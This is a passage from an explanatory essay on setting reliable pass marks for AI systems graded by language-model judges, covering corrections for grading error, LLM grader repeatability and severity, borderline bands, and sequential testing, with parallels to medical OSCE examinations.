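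The shared error must also be the right size. In Quesmed's case, the warning shot was one of about thirty criteria. Suppose a mistake on it changes the overall grade by one step and the item score by about 3 points out of 100, far less than the 20 points that go with a real difference of one grade. If all the errors in the example were like this, the slope would be only 13.2 and the strong systems' pass mark would be 59.5, hardly better than with independent errors. A general bias towards an answer's style could affect many criteria at once and push the pass mark the other way. Without measuring these errors, nobody can tell in which direction a single model's pass mark is wrong.

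Checking that the model's marks are right on average does not help either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example from research that uses models in place of human participants. If a model marks one group 2 points too high and an equally large group 2 points too low, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by 4 points.

### Averaging and correcting

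An evaluator can try to correct the regression line in several ways. The next table shows the pass mark each would give for the strong systems, whose correct pass mark is 50. In the middle column, the errors in the item scores have a covariance of 12 with the first grader's errors only. In the last column, the graders' errors correlate with one another at 0.56, the figure from Hossain and colleagues' three models, but not with the item scores.

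| Remedy | All errors independent | Item scores share the first grader's errors | Graders share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 44.4 | 61.2 |
| Average the grades of four graders | 54.0 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
| Divide the slope by the correlation between two graders | 50.0 | 22.0 | 57.6 |
| Use a second grader as an instrument | 50.0 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| Collect answers centred on the borderline | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

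Averaging is the simplest. With a reliability of λ for one grade, the average of m independent grades has a reliability of:

mλ ÷ [1 + (m − 1)λ]

Averaging four independent grades raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.86 and lowers the pass mark from 61.2 to 54. Each further grade helps less, and it takes 18 to get within one point of the true pass mark.

If the graders' errors correlate at 0.56, four graders are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number could not bring the pass mark below 57.6. These figures are only a guide, because Hossain and colleagues studied choices between two answers, and errors in overall grades may be more or less correlated. The same paper suggests combining leading models with small open models, since the errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of both had more than twice the effective size of the leading models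 alone.

Dividing the slope by the reliability requires less grading, since two grades per answer are enough to estimate the reliability from their correlation. If the errors are independent, 12 ÷ 0.6 recovers the true slope of 20, but the corrected estimate is less precise. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, corrected the relation between blood pressure and a marker of kidney function in pregnant women, where a single blood pressure reading also had a reliability of 0.6. The estimate rose from 1.18 to 2.04, and its 95% confidence interval almost doubled in width, from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

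They compared this correction with simulation-extrapolation, in which the analyst adds more random error to the measurements, records how the slope falls, and extends the trend back to zero error. In their simulations, simulation-extrapolation typically left the estimate 19% too low, whereas dividing by the reliability was almost unbiased. For the strong systems in the example, simulation-extrapolation with a quadratic curve would give a slope of 16.9 and a pass mark of 54.3. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) applied simulation-extrapolation to scores from LLM judges in research on interviews, estimating the judges' reliability from a measure of their agreement, which assumes that what the judges agree on is correct.

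*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) shows how much the choice of second grader matters. In the study, models rated how much AI could help with tasks from various occupations. On 114 tasks, the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated at 0.77 with those of another Claude model and at 0.41 with those of GPT-4o mini. Dividing the example's slope of 12 by these correlations would lead to pass marks of 56 and 37. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family are better choices for such a correction, but they seem to be worse choices if they agree partly because they make the same mistakes. The lower correlation is not obviously right either, since the two companies' models may have understood the question differently.

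Both versions of the correction fail badly when the item scores share the grader's errors. In that case the slope is already too steep, and dividing it by 0.6 makes it steeper, which produces the pass mark of 22 in the table.

Errors-in-variables regression, a family of methods that allow for error on the horizontal axis, can deal with this case. One version uses a second grade as an "instrument":

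slope = covariance of second grade and item score ÷ covariance of second grade and first grade

Suppose a model marks the rubric and gives the first grade, and an expert gives the second grade without seeing the model's marks or grade. The expert's errors are unrelated to the model's, so they drop out of both covariances. The model's shared errors drop out too, because the formula never relates the model's grade to its item scores. This leaves 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The second grader can be quite unreliable, as long as their errors are independent of the model's and there are enough answers. Reversing the roles does not work, because using the model's grade as the instrument for the expert's brings back the shared errors, and the pass mark is again 22.

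*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) uses the same idea without a human grader. Canen and Enamorado split the data, have a model measure the same thing from each part, and use one measurement as the instrument for the other. When they reanalysed a study of gendered language in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects on how often other members reacted to speeches grew by 50–100%.

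They distinguish random variation in a model's output from the model's systematic error, and their method removes only the first. This is a serious limitation for graders. In Kishore's simulated example, repeated runs of one prompt and model agreed at 0.93, and a correction based on that figure would lower the pass mark only from 61.2 to 59.9. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines at least three imperfect labels. It handles categories, so it suits a short grading scale better than formulas for continuous measurements do. But three models that share a misunderstanding would still be a poor substitute for an expert.

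If experts can grade only some of the answers, the choice of answers matters. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a model to label which LinkedIn job postings were remote. The model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Checking the jobs labelled remote did not reveal the problem, because those labels were mostly right. Farahat corrected the estimate with a blind audit of both labelled groups. To set a pass mark, experts would need to regrade answers from every grade the model had given, including fails.

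None of these corrections addresses severity in the grades, which shifts the pass mark even when the slope is correct. An evaluator who uses a model's grades for the slope should therefore take the mean grade from experts.

### Collecting answers near the borderline

The last remedy in the table works because the line pivots at the mean grade, so answers with a mean grade of 1, the borderline grade, give the right pass mark whether the errors are independent or shared. Unlike an examining body, an evaluator can choose the candidates. It can collect answers from older and newer systems, give some systems less time or fewer tools, and add weaker or stronger answers until the mean grade is close to 1. The answers should also vary in quality, because the mean will never be exactly 1 and a wide spread makes the grades more reliable.

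The evaluator cannot just take answers that one grader has called borderline, because grading error distorts that selection, as it does in the borderline-group method. In the strong group, these answers have an average true grade of 1.56 and an average score of 61.2, the same as the original pass mark. If other graders regraded the selected answers, the evaluator would see that they are too good and could add weaker ones.

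Evaluators could build a set of reference answers with trustworthy grades by using a method from research on training human examiners. In *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, three of the researchers independently watched and scored three real student performances, then agreed on a score and an explanation for each. This would be slow, but a set for one task might need only a few dozen answers.

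A harder problem is that borderline answers from weak and strong systems may differ in kind. A weak system's borderline answer may leave out many minor points and so score 50. A strong system's is more likely to be thorough but contain one serious mistake, and might score 85. The two groups then have different true regression lines, and a pass mark based on the weak system's answers would pass answers from the strong system that contain serious mistakes. The evaluator can check for this by taking answers that experts have given the same grade and comparing their scores across systems. If the scores differ widely, no single pass mark on the total represents the standard, and the rubric needs heavier weights or a separate requirement for the most important criteria.

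Once an evaluator has a sound pass mark for a task, they can apply it to new systems without refitting the regression line, as long as the task, the rubric and the exact version of the model grader stay the same. Keeping the pass mark fixed prevents it from drifting upwards as systems improve. But each new task needs its own set of borderline answers, and the best systems will produce fewer and fewer of them.

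## Decisions close to the pass mark

Even if an evaluator has collected enough borderline answers and put the pass mark exactly where it should be, a system close to the mark may pass one day and fail the next. Whether it would get the same result twice depends on how much random error the scores contain and how far the system is from the mark. EverydayBench's pass rates, which fell steeply as the pass mark rose, are relevant only to whether the mark is in the right place.

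### The chance of passing

If the errors in a candidate's score follow a bell curve:

chance of passing = Φ((true score − pass mark) ÷ SEM)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, not the reliability coefficient with the same symbol. If a candidate's chance of passing each sitting is p, two sittings give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is the chance of passing both plus the chance of failing both.

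| True score | Passes (SEM 4) | Same result twice (SEM 4) | Passes (SEM 2) | Same result twice (SEM 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the pass mark | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points above | 69% | 57% | 84% | 73% |
| 4 points above | 84% | 73% | 98% | 96% |
| 8 points above | 98% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 4 points, a candidate whose true score is 2 points above the pass mark fails nearly one attempt in three. A more reliable test narrows the range of true scores above the mark at which candidates fail this often, but a candidate whose true score is exactly at the mark has an even chance of failing however reliable the test is.

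Greater reliability also does not correct a misplaced pass mark. If the mark is 3 points too high, the same candidate's true score is 1 point below it, and the candidate passes 40% of the time. Cutting the SEM from 4 to 0.5 would reduce that to 2%, making the results more consistent but nearly always wrong for this candidate, who should pass.

Decision consistency is the share of all candidates who would get the same result on two equivalent tests. It depends heavily on how many candidates score near the pass mark. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and a standard error of measurement of 4. Consistency is 82% if the pass mark is at the mean, 89% if it is one standard deviation below, and 98% if it is two below. An examination that nearly everyone passes can therefore have high decision consistency even if its scores are no more precise than those of an examination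 that fewer people pass.

*Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* covers 442 PLAB 2 examinations, which typically had 35 candidates each. In 440 of them, at least one candidate scored within one SEM of the pass mark.

### Marking the same work twice

An AI system's result can change because the system writes a different answer or because the grader marks the same answer differently. Researchers can isolate the second cause by having the grader mark the same answers again.

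Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for rubric verdicts in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In September 2026 they ran Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning, five times on 819 pairs of a chemistry answer and a criterion. They put the question in two ways, and 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once with one and 3.3% with the other. Every verdict that changed had an average probability of "met" within 0.1 of 0.5, as the formula would predict.

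These are verdicts on single criteria, so their effect on whether an answer passes depends on the pass rule. If the same rate applied to a task with 48 criteria, each answer would have one or two unstable verdicts. Under *DAYJOB*'s strict rule, a single unstable verdict could fail an otherwise perfect answer. With a pass mark of 90%, unstable verdicts could change the result only for answers within one or two criteria of the mark.

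Stable verdicts can still be wrong. In the main test, Jev agreed on 81% of the criteria with the teaching assistants who had marked the chemistry answers. Few of its verdicts changed between runs, so most of the disagreements must have recurred every time. Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, gave identical verdicts and probabilities on all the work it marked twice, but agreed with the assistants on only 80% of the criteria.

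Much of the other evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a grader picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. A changed verdict in these comparisons means a different winner or a move to or from a tie, so the rates of change give little direct evidence of how often a pass would become a fail. Three such studies are *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026).

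| | Yorke | Ayyagari | Yagubyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini |
| Comparisons | 500 | 5,000 | 29 |
| Runs of each | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| What the rate measures | Two runs disagree | Two runs disagree | A run departs from the most common result |
| Rate | 21.2% | 0.13% to 5.16%, depending on the grader | 13.6% on average, 56% at most |

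The rates are on different scales. If 14% of runs differ from the most common result, two runs picked at random disagree about 24% of the time. Yagubyan also made the test harder by choosing answers of similar quality, shuffling their order, and leaving the models' temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at its usual value. Some of the changes in the result therefore reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. The 56% is possible because a tie counts as a third result, so the most common result can account for less than half the runs.

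Verdicts still changed when Yorke and Ayyagari set the temperature to zero. How often they changed depended mostly on the grader. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed least often and Claude Sonnet 4.5's changed most often, at about 40 times the rate. On a second set of comparisons, both rates were nearly twice as high, but the ratio was again about 40.

As with Jev, the changes were concentrated in close cases. With Gemini as the grader, seven in eight of Ayyagari's comparisons gave the same result in all ten runs. Yorke found that 43.4% of results changed on a rerun when the grader had shown no overall preference, but only about 5% changed when its preference was strong. In Yagubyan's study, the result of the median comparison changed 4% of the time with one grader and 6% with the other, far below the average.

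A benchmark's overall score can barely change even when many individual results do. In Yorke's study, the total moved by only about one point out of 100 between identical runs, because the changes on individual prompts nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one system and 49 towards the other. The overall score is therefore stable enough for comparing two systems, but it isn't enough for deciding whether a particular answer is fit to use.

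An evaluator could also make a grader more repeatable without making it better. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6% of results changed on a rerun. However, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and 41.6% of results differed from those under the original instructions. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so Yorke could not tell which version was right.

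### Models that agree where examiners split

Graders can also agree too well. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

Three of the essays reached the right conclusion on a question about company law, but did not cite the provision that is decisive in the reference answer. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. It is unclear from the rules which range applies when an essay omits the decisive provision. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

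The Thai bar examination usually requires about half marks over a whole session. If each essay needed 5 out of 10, the first examiner would fail all three essays and the other two examiners would pass them. The first examiner's general severity doesn't fully explain this difference, since that examiner's average on the other twelve essays was 5.5, compared with 6.3 and 6.1 for the other two.

The models mostly agreed with the majority. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed essays an average score of 5 or more, and three gave averages between 4.5 and 4.9. The other, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave an average of 2.3 but scored one of the essays 5.5, so no model consistently matched the stricter reading.

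Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. Without the disputed essays, the figures are 0.73 and 0.79, so the models were only slightly more consistent than the examiners on the rest. Most of the difference comes from a single question on which nearly all the models adopted the same interpretation.

Disagreement among models would have been a poor way to choose which essays needed a second look. The examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8, but the three leading models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiners gave another essay 6, 6 and 7, and the models gave it 7, 4 and 6. If essays had gone to people whenever the models disagreed, the second would have been sent rather than the first, even though the examiners disagreed far more about the first.

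Three essays and one dissenting examiner are not much evidence, and the examiners had not practised marking together. The dissenter may have been too harsh. But the examining body has to choose between the two readings by clarifying its rules, because the choice is a decision about the standard and more marking under the existing rules cannot settle it.

### Moving the pass mark by one SEM

Exam scores are imprecise, but an examining body can choose whether it more often passes candidates who should fail or fails candidates who should pass. RCEM adds up the pass marks for its 16 stations and then adds one SEM, as PLAB 2 did. A body that wanted to give candidates the benefit of the doubt could subtract one SEM instead.

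| True score | Passes if the mark is one SEM lower | Passes if the mark is unchanged | Passes if the mark is one SEM higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SEM below the standard | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| At the standard | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| One SEM above the standard | 98% | 84% | 50% |

Raising the pass mark by one standard error of measurement (SEM) reduces false passes, but more competent candidates fail and have to resit. Lowering it by one SEM reduces false fails, but more incompetent candidates pass, which puts patients at risk. Neither change makes results near the new mark more repeatable, because candidates close to that mark still have about an even chance of passing. They are stronger candidates if the mark was raised and weaker ones if it was lowered.

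Adding the SEM to the pass mark is the natural choice for a licence to practise. Subtracting it makes more sense early in training, when later tests can still catch a weak student and a wrongful fail might end a career. For an AI system, the choice depends on what happens after a fail. If someone simply runs the task again or does it by hand, a false fail wastes some time, whereas a false pass may give a clinician a dangerous answer.

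An error margin should be set for the score on which the decision is based. The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021) adds a margin to the pass mark for the whole examination. Students must also pass two thirds of the stations, but the pass marks for single stations have no added margin. Random errors partly cancel over an examination. With 16 equally imprecise stations, the typical error in the total is four times that of one station, so adding a margin at every station would raise the total pass mark by four times as much as one margin for the whole examination.

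An evaluator also needs to know which errors the SEM includes. An SEM calculated by rerunning a model grader on the same answers leaves out error from the choice of tasks and from the grader's severity. If the grader gave nearly the same scores each time, this SEM would be close to zero, and adding it to the pass mark would give almost no protection against passing a system that should fail.

Medical schools have also used the SEM to decide what happens after a student fails. In 2008, *The practical value of the standard error of measurement* described 1,571 candidates, 132 of whom had borderline or lower scores. Of these, 45% were more than one SEM below the pass mark. By the third cohort, a student's SEM band strongly predicted whether they received immediate remediation and a resit, or instead repeated the year or withdrew. Staff may have used the bands to decide who could resit, which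 would explain part of this association.

### Leaving a band undecided

An evaluator can keep the mark where it is and have a person review scores close to it. Suppose scores more than one SEM above the mark pass automatically, scores more than one SEM below it fail automatically, and a person reviews the rest. A candidate whose true score is one SEM below the mark then has a 2% chance of passing automatically, and a candidate whose true score is one SEM above it has a 2% chance of failing automatically. Raising the mark by one SEM instead would also give the first candidate a 2% chance of passing, but it would give the second a 50% chance of failing.

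The undecided band reduces both kinds of error, but it means more work for the reviewers or more expense for whoever pays them. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 10 and an SEM of 4, they would review 19% of candidates if the pass mark were one standard deviation below the mean, and 31% if it were at the mean. The reviewers also have to judge better than the grader did. Two reviewers might reach opposite decisions on essays like the three disputed ones from Thailand.

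Sending the undecided cases to another model is cheaper but seems to add little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the effect of passing Jev's less confident verdicts to one of three fast, inexpensive language models. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the combination matched the best language model for less than half the cost on seven of nine sets of material.

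An undecided band cannot catch an answer that the first grader confidently misjudges, because that answer never reaches the second grader. The second grader would probably have misjudged it as well. On criteria with several levels, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some graders also give no scores within the band. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5. With a pass mark of 5 and a band from 4 to 6, none of them would have gone to a person, including the three that the examiners disagreed about.

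### Marking again

Repeated grading reduces chance errors. The evaluator pays for the extra runs, which is usually far cheaper than human review. If a grader marks the same work m times and all of its random error varies from run to run, the SEM of the average is the original SEM divided by √m. The grader's severity is the same in every run, so it stays in the average:

chance of passing = Φ((true score + severity − pass mark) × √m ÷ SEM)

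A strict grader has negative severity here. The candidate in the earlier example is 2 points above the pass mark, and the SEM for a single marking is 4.

| Times marked | Passes with an unbiased grader | Passes with a grader 3 points too strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 40% |
| 4 | 84% | 31% |
| 16 | 98% | 16% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% |

Repeating the test helps a candidate just above the pass mark if the grader is unbiased, but makes a wrong fail nearly certain if the grader is strict. A lenient grader would make a wrong pass nearly certain for a candidate just below the mark, and the public would bear the consequences.

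Ayyagari's data include a real case of graders that score consistently but differ in severity. In a separate test, the models scored single answers out of 10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most consistent. It gave an average score of 7.9, while Gemini gave the same answers an average of 9.6. Averaging more runs of either model would estimate this gap more precisely but would not reduce it.

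Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needs 11 runs, on average, to match the result of all 50 runs 95% of the time. The least stable comparisons need 15. These figures are a useful guide to how many runs are enough to find the grader's usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong.

A second attempt at an OSCE reduces the effect of examiner severity, because the candidate normally meets new examiners and their differences partly cancel out. Rerunning a model grader is more like showing the same examiner the same recording again. To correct the grader's severity, the evaluator needs anchors marked by people.

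### Stopping when the result is clear

A fixed-length test takes as much effort for candidates who are obviously good as for those near the pass mark. *The benefits of sequential testing*, by Homer, Fuller and Pell, describes the sequential OSCE, in which everyone takes a screening test and only the weaker candidates take a second one. At the UK medical school in *Understanding students’ self-efficacy and motivation in sequential OSCE*, all students start with 12 stations.

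The second test mainly prevents false fails, because a weak candidate who gets through the screening test by luck never takes it. To prevent false passes as well, the school can set the screening mark above the pass mark. If the screening mark is two SEMs higher, a candidate exactly at the standard has only a 2% chance of skipping the second test. Weaker candidates have to take extra stations and wait longer, but the school doesn't have to run those stations for everyone else.

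Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing the OSCE*, report that the sequential design saves money and that students accept it, but that the full gain in reliability depends on good stations. The evidence on savings is weaker than it may look because, according to *Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran*, most earlier studies used old results to work out what a sequential examination would have decided, rather than running one.

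An evaluator can use a sequential probability ratio test to check after every task whether there is enough evidence to pass or fail an AI system. Suppose a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks should pass, one that succeeds on 80% should fail, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error in each case. The evaluator starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8) after each success and by 0.5 (0.1 ÷ 0.2) after each failure. The system passes when the number reaches 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) and fails when it falls to 1/19.

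A system that succeeds on every task passes after 25, and one that fails the first five is rejected. Systems with a true success rate of 80% or 90% would need roughly 60 to 75 tasks on average, compared with about 133 in a fixed-length test with the same risks of error. A system at about 85% would need well over 100, and its chances of passing and failing would still be nearly equal. The evaluator therefore saves effort on clear cases and spends the most on systems near the pass mark, where each extra task also uses up unpublished material.

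The calculation requires a new task each time, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence. The evaluator also has to fix the stopping rule in advance, since stopping as soon as the success rate is above the pass mark could pass a weak system after one lucky task. If the grader is too lenient, the test will reach the wrong result sooner.

The choice of tasks can shorten the test further. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test difficulty, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the candidate's ability and the task's difficulty. If that chance is p, the information a task gives about ability is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance, so a task the candidate has a 50% chance of passing gives nearly as much information as three with a 90% chance.

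In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) apply this idea to language models. To estimate the difficulty of their test items, they had each of nine reference models attempt every item 40 times. A new model then gets items close to its level, and if the bank has too few, a search procedure creates items that the model passes about half the time.

Their aim is to measure each model's ability, so the items are chosen to match that ability. For a pass or fail decision, the items should instead be close to the standard, where a borderline system would get about half of them right. A much stronger system will get nearly all of them right, and the evaluator does not need to know exactly how strong it is. The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every candidate, but the order differed between people and AI models in the Spanish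 specialty examinations. The evaluator would therefore have to estimate difficulty from AI systems' results rather than human results.

Choosing items only for their information would also leave out some that matter. A borderline system should almost always rule out a torn artery before sending a patient home, so an item that tests this gives little information about where the system is on the scale. An evaluator would still want to include the item and fail any system that misses it.
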